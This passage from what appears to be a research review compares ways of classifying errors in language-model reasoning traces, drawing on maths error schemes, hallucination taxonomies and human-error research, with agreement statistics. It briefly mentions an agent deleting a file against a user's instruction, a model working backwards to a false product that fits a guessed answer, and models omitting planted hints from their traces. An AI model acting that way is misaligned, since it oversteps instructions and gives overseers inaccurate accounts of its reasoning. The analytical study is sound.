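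These are good figures. Annotators seem to have found naming the kind of error about as easy as noticing it, which is hard to reconcile with the word "intractability", but Liang and colleagues had made the task easier in several ways. They had no separate categories for concepts or comprehension, so annotators never had to tell these apart from logic. They kept only answers with at most one typical kind of error, and excluded answers whose independent errors had no clear order. They also dropped the work of any annotator whose accuracy against the settled labels fell below 90%.

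The fall from 0.91 to 0.70 for computing errors is surprising, because calculation ought to be the clearest category. Perhaps the calculation in harder problems is often algebra. If a model loses a term while rearranging an equation, one annotator may label the mistake a computing error and another may label it a wrongly formulated equation.

Coarse categories also contain less information. Liang and colleagues asked two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, to correct wrong answers with and without a label for the kind of error. For computing errors, the label raised DeepSeek-R1's success from 71.2% to 73.0% and GPT-4o's from 66.4% to 68.2%. The gains for logic errors were slightly smaller and not statistically significant. Perhaps the label "logic error" adds little information beyond the fact that something is wrong.

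### Several explanations for one step

Step 1 of the pen trace reads "10/4 = 2.5, so 3 pens are free", and step 3 reads "7 × 3 = 24". Both MathDebugger and ErrorRadar label only the first error, so step 3 would get no label in either, even though it is easy to classify on its own and step 1 is not.

| Scheme | Step 1 | Step 3, taken alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | computing, or possibly logic | computing |
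| Yan and colleagues | reasoning, knowledge or misreading | calculation |

Under the equation rule, step 1 is probably a computing error, because the model correctly wrote 10/4 and the definition of computing errors includes bad approximations. An annotator could still object that rounding up is the wrong method here, which would make it a logic error. The computing label is also odd, since the model's arithmetic is fine and its mistake is about how the offer works.

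The five categories for pupils leave more room for argument:

- Logic: it does not follow from 2.5 groups of four that three pens are free.
- Concept: the model doesn't know that an incomplete group should be dropped.
- Comprehension: the model took "every fourth pen is free" to mean a free pen for every four pens or part of four.

All three descriptions fit the text. The first is about the step itself, while the other two are guesses about why the model wrote it.

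Yan and colleagues had the same problem when annotating pupils' work. For example, a question asks for the perimeter of a rectangle, and the pupil calculates the area. One annotator calls this a knowledge error because the pupil doesn't know what a perimeter is, and another says the pupil misread the question. Under the guidelines, annotators look for signs in the pupil's work that the pupil understood the concept. If they still disagree, an expert decides. Yan and colleagues removed the cases that nobody could settle. During a trial run, annotators had already asked for a clearer boundary between reasoning and knowledge errors, and the researchers had added examples and decision rules.

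Even so, experts had difficulty with the finished categories. Three people with expertise in education took the same test as the models. They found the first wrong step in 69.8% of cases and chose the reference category in 60.7%. Their success varied a lot by category:

| Reference category | Experts chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Calculation | 76% |
| Misread picture | 67% |
| Misread question | 54% |
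| Reasoning | 48% |
| Knowledge | 35% |

The experts first worked independently, then discussed their disagreements. Yan and colleagues don't say whether these scores are from before or after the discussion. If they are from after it, the categories are even harder to apply than the scores suggest.

Teachers can question a pupil to find the cause of an error, which annotators of a finished trace can't do. In the 1970s, the Australian educator Anne Newman developed an interview for pupils who had got a word problem wrong. The teacher asks the pupil to read the question aloud, say what it asks for, explain how to find the answer, work it through and write the answer down. The teacher then assigns the error to the first stage the pupil fails: reading, comprehension, transformation (choosing a method), process skills or encoding (writing the answer). For example, a pupil who explains the pen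 offer wrongly has made a comprehension error, while one who explains it correctly and still rounds up must have failed at a later stage.

One could ask a model the same questions, but its replies would be new text and no better evidence than the original trace of how it reached step 1.

Occasionally the trace itself contains the evidence. In the self-correcting version of the pen trace, the model writes that "half a group earns nothing", so it evidently knew the rule, and "knowledge error" is a poor label for its first step. A codebook could allow concept and comprehension labels only when the annotator can quote a supporting passage, such as a line that misstates the offer. Without such a passage, step 1 would get a label like "conclusion does not follow from the stated result".

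### Free-text reasons and separate labels for premises

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses no error categories. Annotators read 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, all written by one model, and explained the first error in their own words. The manual gives calculation errors, formula errors and misunderstandings only as examples. Annotators were also asked to mention every possible view of what went wrong. For step 1 of the pen trace, an annotator could write that the model either misread the offer or rounded the wrong way, without choosing between the two.

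This reflects the uncertainty but produces no categories to count. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed discrepancies, especially about whether the solution was correct and where the first error was. Zeng and colleagues report no agreement figure. Agreement on the reasons would be hard to measure because someone must judge whether two explanations mean the same thing. When GPT-4 judged whether other models' explanations matched the annotators' reasons, it agreed with a human 82% of the time. Free text is probably most useful before a taxonomy exists, as a source of categories.

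A more structured way to avoid choosing a single cause is to split the step. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, studied familiar logic puzzles that they had altered so that the well-known answer no longer fitted. They treated each sentence as a step and divided it into a premise and a conclusion, which annotators judged separately:

| Premise | Conclusion | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
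| right | right | logically sound step |
| right | wrong | deductive failure |
| wrong | wrong | compounded failure |
| wrong | right | fortuitous correctness |

A fifth label covers sentences that only restate something. Annotators could then add more specific labels, including several to the same step. One of these, "cascading error", marks a premise that comes from an earlier wrong conclusion, so inherited errors stay visible.

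This works well for step 1 of the pen trace. The premise (10/4 = 2.5) is right and the conclusion (3 free pens) is wrong, so annotators can label the step a deductive failure without deciding what the model misunderstood. Step 3 is harder because its premise, that Maya pays for seven pens, is wrong, and its conclusion can be read in two ways. If the conclusion is "the bill is $24", it is right by luck, and the step shows fortuitous correctness. If it is "7 × 3 = 24", it is false, and the step is a compounded failure. The codebook would need to specify whether annotators should judge the equation or the amount it stands for.

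The specific labels have a flaw too. "Insufficient evidence" is a label for a flawed premise, but its definition describes a true premise that is too weak to support the conclusion, and such a premise is right by the table above. Insufficient evidence was the most common premise error in all five models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared.

Three annotators labelled 50 traces independently, and pairs of them agreed 89% to 93% of the time. That is encouraging, but the figures aren't corrected for chance agreement, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't say whether two annotators had to match on the specific labels as well as the broad ones to count as agreeing.

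### Code and audio

Mathematical categories face a harder test when the task is not mathematics. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, gave four reasoning models short Python programs with inputs and asked them to work out the output without running the code. The models failed 1,424 times on valid inputs. From the failed traces, the researchers derived nine categories:

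- computation: adding 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 and getting 9;
- indexing: stepping through a list in the wrong direction;
- control flow: treating a false condition as true;
- skipped statements: leaving out updates inside a loop;
- misreported output: reaching "aaayyyaba" and reporting "aaayyyaab";
- misread input: getting the length of a string wrong;
- misjudged built-in function: assuming the wrong default sorting order;
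- hallucination: claiming that the program fails when it doesn't;
- lack of verification: accepting 2639 as a prime factor without checking.

Computation errors account for nearly half of the categorised failures, so that category transfers well. "Logic" mostly splits into indexing, control flow and skipped statements. These categories are better because they refer to parts of a program, and an annotator can run the program to check whether a condition was true or which element a loop had reached.

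The hallucination category is less clear. One model calculated the even-numbered terms of a list correctly up to the 28th and then made up the remaining large numbers. An annotator could reasonably call this a computation error or a skipped step instead. Three authors labelled the traces independently, three others reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by consensus. They report no agreement figure from before that discussion, so readers can't tell how often the annotators chose different labels.

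Mathematical categories are much less useful for audio. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,872 traces of models answering questions about recordings. Its single "reasoning error" category includes both invalid inferences and arithmetic mistakes, yet covers only 8.6% of the wrong steps. Another 76% are errors about the recording itself: a sound that isn't there, misheard words, events in the wrong order, or a wrong description of a voice or instrument. The remaining 15% link evidence to the wrong thing, such as the wrong speaker or answer option. A typical mathematics scheme would put most of these errors under "misread the problem".

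The percentages count steps, not separate mistakes, so errors carried over from earlier steps inflate them. If one step includes a dog bark that never happened and a later step uses it to choose an answer, both steps count as existence errors.

To check the labels, two members of Zhao and colleagues' research team independently reviewed 200 traces. They agreed on the position of errors over 95% of the time and on their type over 85%. If the figure for type refers to wrong steps, and the 200 traces had the same mix of types as the whole dataset, 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. But the sample came only from traces on which two language models had already agreed about every label, including the type, so it shows how well people agree on clear cases. Zhao and colleagues themselves seem to have had doubts about the boundaries between types, because they test models only on finding wrong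 steps, not on naming the type.

The evidence on agreement about types is thus quite uneven:

| Study | Material | Annotators | Agreement on type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | 2,000 answers | two graduates per answer | kappa 0.70 to 0.91, apparently before adjudication |
| Yan and colleagues | 2,500 pupils' answers | about ten education experts | three experts matched the reference label 60.7% of the time, stage unclear |
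| Zeng and colleagues | 2,999 solutions | two trained annotators per solution | none (free text) |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 50 traces | three independent annotators | 89% to 93%, apparently before discussion |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | 1,424 failed traces | three authors, then three reviewers | none, consensus only |
| Zhao and colleagues | 200 preselected traces | two team members | over 85%, before discussion |

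### Which distinctions to keep

The distinction between a wrong value and a wrong setup has the best support. Annotators can apply it whenever a step shows both the expression and its result, and it works for code as well as mathematics. It is less reliable for long algebra and of little use for audio, where arithmetic is rare.

Separating false premises from faulty inferences also looks promising outside mathematics. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made this distinction for puzzles, and Zhao and colleagues reserve "reasoning error" for steps whose premises are mostly correct. The evidence so far is raw percentages from small or preselected samples, so anyone who adopts the distinction should measure agreement again. A separate label for inherited errors is useful for the same kinds of trace.

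Logic, concept and comprehension are a poor set of categories even within mathematics, because choosing between them usually depends on what caused the error, which the trace doesn't show. Completeness is harder to apply outside mathematics, because a proof has fairly settled standards for what it must justify, but an agent booking a flight has no comparable standard for how much of its reasoning to write down.

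Mathematics schemes are also little help with false or unsupported statements about the world. Step 5 of the pen trace, "Shops charge no tax on pens, so this stands", could count as an unwarranted assumption under Zheng and colleagues' scheme and as a knowledge error under Yan and colleagues' scheme. Annotators following the MR-GSM8K manual would probably leave it unmarked, because their instructions are not to mark an unnecessary step that doesn't affect the result. That rule makes sense for grading homework, but not for predicting harm to people who rely on the trace.

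## Borrowing categories from hallucination research

Hallucination research offers categories for claims like "Shops charge no tax on pens", which error schemes for mathematics handle badly. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt the standard definition of hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word originally referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the original text.

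The steps in a reasoning trace don't all rely on a single source. One step may rely on the question, another on a retrieved document, an earlier step or general knowledge. Anyone who borrows categories from hallucination research therefore has to decide what annotators should check each step against.

### Two ways to divide hallucinations

Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a hotel database lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced but doesn't give its location. A model that calls the hotel expensive produces an intrinsic hallucination. If the model instead says that the hotel is moderately priced and in San Diego, the location is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it may well be correct.

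The other division is between faithfulness and factuality. Text is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it is true of the world. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, give the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful. (The faithfulness of a trace to the process behind its answer is a different property.)

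### One sentence, several labels

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed from one paper to the next. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if the model misused material from the document. One of their examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't confirm that he had held it. Under the definition by Ji and colleagues, this hallucination would be extrinsic unless the article contradicted the claim.

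*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two main categories, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination contradicts known facts or invents new ones, such as a "Parisian tiger" that died out because of the Eiffel Tower. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning. The survey illustrates a departure from the model's own reasoning with a model that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then writes x = 3, which would count as a calculation error in most mathematics schemes.

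In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses hallucination with factuality. They return to the older pair of terms but redefine them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. A false statement that is consistent with both is not a hallucination.

The table applies the three schemes to the same outputs. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, because the papers don't discuss every example.

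| Output | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A summary adds that vaccine trials have begun in China, which the article doesn't mention | extrinsic | factuality, if the claim is false | intrinsic |
| A model with training data up to September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo" | extrinsic | factuality | not a hallucination |
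| "2x = 8, so x = 3" | intrinsic, if the equation counts as the source | faithfulness | intrinsic, on the same condition |

Even the "extrinsic" label in the second row is debatable. Ji and colleagues note that research on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source. "Tokyo" contradicts world knowledge, so under that convention the answer would be intrinsic.

Bang and colleagues' distinction is useful in practice because the two problems need different repairs. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but teaches it no new facts. Annotators, however, can't look up what was in the training data. *HalluLens* avoids this problem by asking about Wikipedia articles, which most models have probably seen, and about things that don't exist. Neither method helps with a trace about an arbitrary topic.

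A codebook for traces would do better to replace "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with labels that name the comparison, so that annotators know where to look: "contradicts the question", "has no support in the question or the documents", and "false according to a public reference work".

### How well annotators agree

Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, label 660 summaries by ten models. They deliberately chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic hallucination detectors. Annotators marked suspicious stretches of text as one of three kinds:

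- unwanted: a clear hallucination, either intrinsic or extrinsic;
- benign: a clear hallucination, but one that a reader would accept because world knowledge or logic supports it;
- questionable: people could reasonably differ on whether it is a hallucination.

Each summary then took the worst label that the annotator had given to any part of it. Krippendorff's alpha depended on which labels were included:

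| Labels compared | Alpha |
| --- | --- |
| consistent or unwanted | 0.748 |
| consistent and benign together, or unwanted | 0.679 |
| consistent and benign together, questionable, or unwanted | 0.58 |

Borderline cases account for much of the disagreement. These figures probably overstate agreement, because annotators discussed their disagreements in a second round. Alpha in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, partly because even experienced annotators overlooked hallucinations. Taking the worst label also hides some disagreement, since two people who object to different sentences can still give the summary the same label. None of the three figures measures whether annotators could tell intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

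The borderline labels also affect how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted (49%), but tied for seventh-lowest when benign and questionable ones also counted (84%).

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement. They collected 4,000 answers by one model to Arabic questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for five broad types and 0.80 for 22 fine ones. Some of the fine types are closely related, such as an unsupported claim and an "over-specific addition".

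These numbers come from research assistants reviewing answers that one expert per subject had already labelled. A reviewer who can see a plausible label is likely to accept it, so two people labelling the same answers from scratch would probably agree less often. The answers were also easier to label than a reasoning trace, because the experts had a verified reference answer for every question and half of the marked errors were at most six words long.

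This dataset contains few reasoning errors. Of the 2,419 marked errors, only about 27 (1.1%) were logical inconsistencies, while 58.9% were factual contradictions, such as a wrong date or name. Annotators could have disagreed about every logical error with little effect on the overall kappa.

In *AgentHallu*, a study of agents, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report raw agreement before discussion of 98.9% on whether a run was hallucinated, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. The first figure is high because they define a hallucinated run as one with a wrong final answer, and annotators were given the right answer. By that definition, nothing in the pen trace is a hallucination, including the tax claim. Their categories also go well beyond unsupported claims. "Reasoning hallucination" includes wrong calculations, and "tool-use hallucination" includes forgetting to call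 a tool.

### Errors inserted by editing

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured annotators' agreement on errors that a language model had inserted. The model was given a correct answer or summary and told to add one error of a given type: a wrong entity, a wrong relation (such as a changed order of events) or an unsupported new statement. Two native speakers per language then independently named the type of error. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi.

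This is good agreement, but annotators saw the original text next to the edited one. Suppose we did the same with a correct solution to the pen problem, changing "2 pens are free" to "3 pens are free" and showing both versions. Anyone could find the error by comparing the two, without knowing how the offer works.

Inserted errors are also easier to classify. The editing model wrote each error from a definition of its category, so most errors fit their category well. Each text had only one error, and annotators could reject edits that produced bad grammar or no hallucination.

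Natural errors are harder to separate. *OptArgus* (2026), which concerns mistakes in mathematical models for optimisation problems, has a detailed three-level taxonomy, but its experts labelled only the major categories for 6,292 natural outputs from 13 models. The paper's reasons are that neighbouring subtypes were hard to tell apart consistently, one output could contain several interacting errors, and some apparent errors were only consequences of an earlier one, like step 2 of the pen trace.

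Agreement on inserted errors is therefore best read as an upper limit. It can show that annotators understand the definitions, so inserted errors are useful for training, but it can't measure coverage, because every inserted error belongs to a category that the researchers had already thought of. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares hallucination datasets, similarly warns that automatic detectors that do well on synthetic errors do not necessarily do well on natural ones.

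### What these categories catch and miss in a trace

Hallucination categories are useful for identifying premises with no source, such as the tax claim, an invented citation or a search result that the agent never received. Mathematics schemes tend to group these together as misreadings or missing knowledge.

Unsupported claims are harder to recognise in a trace than in a summary, because a trace is supposed to go beyond its source. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) studied a model that designs software diagrams from written requirements. Its traces averaged about 4,800 tokens (word fragments), and annotators had to judge whether each departure from the requirements was an unsupported inference or a legitimate elaboration. Traces also contain suppositions, such as "Suppose 3 pens are free", which the model then tests. A supposition isn't a claim,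 so annotators shouldn't mark it.

Other errors contain no unsupported claim at all:

- Invalid inference: "Every pen in the box is blue. This pen is blue. So it came from the box." Both premises may be true, and so may the conclusion, but it doesn't follow. An annotator could call the conclusion extrinsic, but that label doesn't record what went wrong.
- Omitted cases: a model sets out to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number and checks only even values of n. Every sentence is true.
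- Abandoned lines of reasoning: a model starts on a method that would have worked, drops it without a reason and guesses. The method contained no mistake, and the model never says anything false about it.

Some researchers deal with this by widening the meaning of "hallucination". Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, labelled 225 runs of agents that manage industrial equipment. Besides factual errors and references to things that never happened, their five types include broken inferences, skipped steps and actions outside an agent's role. This improves coverage, but "hallucination" then means little more than "error", so a developer learns very little from reading that 68% of runs contained one. The types are more informative. Of the runs with hallucinations, 48.7% contained more than one type, so allowing only one label per run would have lost a lot of information.

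### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier combine the two traditions in four criteria, which are groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Groundedness comes mostly from work on hallucination, and validity covers the faulty inferences and calculations in the mathematics schemes. In their terms, the standard definition of hallucination mixes several criteria, because "unfaithful" text fails groundedness while "nonsensical" text fails validity or coherence.

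A single step can meet more than one criterion. For example, the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76. If both conditions hold, annotators can mark the step as both ungrounded and invalid. This is an advantage over asking them to decide whether a mistake is a hallucination or a logic error.

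Coherence is the hardest to apply. The step "Next, we add 42 to 16", for example, is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42. It may still be valid, since a reader might be able to derive the 42 from the question. How much a model may leave out is a matter of taste, and Lee and Hockenmaier call judgements of coherence inherently subjective. They mention two groups of researchers who annotated the same collection of science explanations and disagreed about whether the statement "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

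Utility causes a different problem because it has two meanings. It can mean that a step belongs to a correct solution, which annotators can check against a reference. It can also mean that the step makes a correct answer more likely. Annotators can't see this in the text, and researchers usually estimate it by having the model continue from that step many times.

The four criteria also do not cover some factual errors. Groundedness compares a step with the question and any documents supplied with it. If a user asks which of two rivers is longer and supplies no documents, a step that gives the wrong length for a river contradicts nothing in the question. A codebook for such tasks needs a separate criterion for factuality, with a list of references that annotators may consult.

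### An applied case

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, used a similar mixture of criteria on multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in six languages. They translated the traces into English and removed the final answer. Annotators then decided which option the rest of the trace supported, or marked it "inconclusive". They also judged whether the trace was logically coherent and contained enough information.

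| Judgement | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which answer the trace supports | 0.70 | 80% |
| Whether the information is sufficient | 0.53 | 79% |
| Whether the reasoning is logically coherent | 0.39 | 69.7% |

The order fits the view that coherence is the most subjective criterion, although "logically coherent" here probably also includes validity. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 72 annotations.

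Hiding the answer turns a vague question about quality into a specific one, but it wouldn't catch every bad trace. With step 5 and the final answer hidden, the pen trace still supports $26, so annotators would find nothing inconsistent.

Two experts had earlier read about 100 traces and drawn up eight kinds of error, plus "other". A language model then applied these categories to a much larger set. It classed 24% of the errors it reported as ambiguous facts, 23% as unsupported claims and 18% as illogical leaps. Ovalle and colleagues checked the model against people on the three judgements in the table, but they don't report how well people agreed with each other, or with the model, on the kind of error. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often each kind occurs.

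The definitions also need work. An "unsupported claim" is any claim that appears in the trace without an explanation or data, even if it is common knowledge. One example is the claim that Africa has the highest population growth rate. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that outside knowledge may support the answer, but they count the claim as an error because the trace contains no evidence for it. Applied strictly, this rule would mark many sentences in an ordinary history essay as errors. Annotators need to know which facts can appear in a trace without support.

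### The pen trace again

The schemes give quite different labels to the three new errors in the pen trace. These are again inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | Step 1: "10/4 = 2.5, so 3 pens are free" | Step 3: "7 × 3 = 24" | Step 5: "Shops charge no tax on pens" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues | intrinsic | no clear type | extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | faithfulness | faithfulness | factuality, where shops do charge tax |
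| Bang and colleagues | intrinsic | probably extrinsic | depends on the training data |
| Lee and Hockenmaier | invalid, arguably also ungrounded | invalid | ungrounded, no utility |
| Ovalle and colleagues | illogical leap | probably "other" | unsupported claim |

Step 1 counts as intrinsic only because a reader can infer from the offer that two pens are free. If readers can make enough such inferences, almost any wrong number in a mathematics problem contradicts the question, so the label no longer separates a misread offer from a bad calculation.

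Step 3 shows why validity and utility need separate labels, since its multiplication is wrong but makes the final answer correct. An annotator limited to a single quality score would have no good way to record both facts.

Hallucination research helps most with step 5, because "no support in the question" describes the error without guessing its cause. Whether the claim is also false depends on where Maya is shopping, so annotators should record its accuracy separately, with "cannot tell" as an option.

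## Borrowing categories from human error research

The categories from mathematics and hallucination research mostly describe what is wrong with a step. Psychologists who study human error more often ask what caused it. If a cook puts salt in the coffee, a psychologist wants to know whether the cook reached for the wrong jar or believed that coffee needs salt. Accident investigators have used these causal categories for decades. Two of their reliability studies had more than 120 annotators each, while most studies of reasoning traces have two or three.

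### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason first sets aside involuntary actions, then asks whether the intended actions went as planned. If they didn't, the error is a slip (a wrong action) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If they did, but the plan was inadequate for the goal, the error is a mistake.

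Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguishes three levels of behaviour:

- skill-based: smooth and automatic, like riding a bicycle;
- rule-based: controlled by a stored rule or procedure, like following a recipe;
- knowledge-based: reasoning from an understanding of how something works because no known rule fits, like working out why an unfamiliar boiler has stopped.

Safety specialists usually combine the two schemes. Slips and lapses happen during skill-based behaviour, and mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. The medical examples in the table below are Reason's. The everyday slip comes from *Human factors*, guidance by Australia's offshore energy regulator (NOPSEMA). The next two everyday examples come from *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA).

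| Type | Everyday example | Medical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | copying 0.13 as 0.31 | prescribing 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg |
| Lapse | forgetting to signal at a junction | giving a dose late |
| Rule-based mistake | misjudging an overtaking manoeuvre in an unfamiliar, underpowered car | using the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems |
| Knowledge-based mistake | replacing the boiler's thermostat when the pump has failed | not knowing that kidney disease calls for a different dose |

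These categories are attractive mainly because they point to a remedy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which are common among highly trained people who don't need to concentrate on what they are doing, but better design can make them less likely. For mistakes, training is the key. A nurse who miscopies 0.13 needs a clearer form or a second person to check the number rather than a course on dosage.

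The same reasoning would be useful for models. If a model can multiply but occasionally writes a wrong product, a developer could give it a calculator, but that won't help if the model has misunderstood the pen offer.

The cause of an error is much less useful for predicting how bad the result will be, so severity needs a separate scale. Reason points out that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is merely embarrassing, while an equally ordinary slip at the controls of a nuclear power plant can be catastrophic.

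### Causes and finished products

One of Norman's examples is a driver who means to stop at the fish store but follows the usual route from work and ends up at home, "fishless". An observer would see an ordinary drive home. It is an error only because the driver meant to stop at the store.

Norman could classify such cases because he knew more than the action. For his own analysis he used slips that the person or an observer had recorded immediately, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking. Even so, he concluded that most slips have several causes. He once said "reputation" instead of "representation" while discussing a speaker's work. The words sound alike and are both nouns, and he may also have had doubts about the speaker's reputation.

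Raymond Panko studies spreadsheet errors, usually with only the finished spreadsheet to examine. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), he notes that Rasmussen's levels came from observing experienced electricians looking for faults. He asks how anyone could tell from a completed spreadsheet whether an error arose during rule-based or knowledge-based work. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), he raises the same objection to the categories of slips and mistakes. Researchers who apply categories designed for observation to finished work must first show that different people can apply them consistently.

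Panko is demanding evidence here, and he doesn't reject causal categories altogether. His revised taxonomy has a category called "slips and lapses", which covers typing errors and pointing at the wrong cell. He also concedes that a taxonomy with no clues about why errors happen is unsatisfactory.

Observing people at work reveals errors that don't appear in the finished product. Panko summarises a 1984 study in which Carl Martin Allwood had students think aloud while solving mathematics problems. They made 327 errors and corrected many of them without help.

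| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Noticed by the student | Share of errors left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | about 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Wrong method or higher-level mathematical error | about 25% | 48% and 25% | 40% |
| Skipped step | 9% | none | 29% |

Someone who saw only the final solutions would have thought execution errors were a minor problem. This is another reason to record self-corrected errors in traces. Allwood's kinds of error are also largely visible in the work itself, so an annotator can see a wrong calculation or a missing step without knowing why it happened.

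Panko's point about finished spreadsheets applies only partly to reasoning traces, which are somewhat like a student thinking aloud. In the self-correcting pen trace, the model writes that half a group earns nothing, so we can infer something about what it had understood. But models often leave out what influenced their answers, as the experiments with planted hints show, and many steps have no commentary.

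### Is 7 × 3 = 24 a slip?

Step 3 of the original pen trace has no commentary. By Reason's test it looks like a slip, because multiplying the number of pens by the price is a sensible plan and only the result is wrong. There are at least four ways to explain it, however:

- The model can multiply 7 by 3 but produced the wrong digit (a slip).
- It had worked out the price of eight pens without writing this down, and lost track of which number it was using (a lapse).
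- It is unreliable at multiplication (a gap in knowledge).
- It had already guessed $26 and needed a bill of $24 (neither a slip nor a lapse, since the false product served the plan).

The text would be identical in all four cases. Most people would guess the first or second, because current models can easily multiply 7 by 3. But that guess relies on what the annotator knows about models, and an annotator with a different opinion of them would choose a different label.

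Evidence from outside the trace can narrow down the cause of an error. A researcher could ask the model for 7 × 3 a hundred times. If it nearly always answers 21, it can do that multiplication, but it may still have lost track or worked backwards in the trace.

A pattern across many errors can also help identify their cause. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines poker agents whose rule is to raise if their estimated chance of winning exceeds a threshold by a set margin. In one case the estimate was 0.42 and the agent needed only about 0.22 to raise. It restated the rule correctly, then declined to raise because its hand had "marginal strength". From that trace alone, an annotator could not tell whether the agent had failed to compare two numbers or had a bias in its decisions. But the agent's errors were almost entirely one-sided, which is better explained by bias, since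 failures to compare numbers should go in both directions.

Developers don't always need to know the cause of an error. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes observed errors, the labels researchers give them, the hidden failure modes behind them and the remedies. Nobody can measure the failure modes directly, and one remedy typically covers several labels. For example, a calculator would have returned 21 whether the model had slipped or was bad at multiplication.

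A codebook can keep much of the distinction between slips and mistakes by having annotators compare each step with the plan written in the trace. In step 3, the plan is "7 × 3", and the result doesn't match it. Annotators can check the label "Result does not match the written expression". This label is close to the distinction between a wrong value and a wrong setup, which worked fairly well in mathematics.

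*RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark of agents that have to find and apply rules, uses similar categories. An agent makes a "rule selection" error when it has the right material but picks the wrong rule, and a "reasoning error" when it has the right rule and evidence but applies the rule incorrectly. Annotators are told to cite observable evidence and not to infer hidden reasoning.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors by the skill the model failed to show, which is riskier, but it includes a "Hard to Analyze" category for errors that are ambiguous or lack context. Such a category is better than a forced guess, and its size shows how often the text was insufficient to classify an error.

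Violations need the same caution. The HSE defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule, and warns that investigators often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations. If an agent deletes a file after the user has told it not to, the annotator can see the instruction and the deletion, but can't tell whether the agent lost track of the instruction or disregarded it. The label "breaks a stated instruction" covers both cases, so the annotator doesn't have to guess which one occurred.

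### Accident investigation: 147 codes and 123 aviators

The most thoroughly tested scheme based on these ideas is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for aviation accidents. It has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Unsafe acts include skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and violations. The US Department of Defense adapted the categories and added 147 more detailed codes, called nanocodes, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence".

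O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested this version on 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers. They had practised using the codes for two hours. Each read a summary of one real accident, involving either an aeroplane (58 aviators) or a helicopter (65), and decided which codes applied.

O'Connor measured agreement on each code with a statistic called r_wg, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected if people answered at random:

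r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ random variance)

It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if they split evenly. With two possible answers, the random variance is (2² − 1)/12 = 0.25.

We can check one of O'Connor's published r_wg values by hand. In the aeroplane accident, 41 of the 58 aviators chose "checklist error" and 17 didn't. Counting each choice as 1 and each rejection as 0 gives a sample variance of (41 × 17)/(58 × 57) = 0.211. So r_wg is 1 − 0.211/0.25 = 0.16, which matches the published value.

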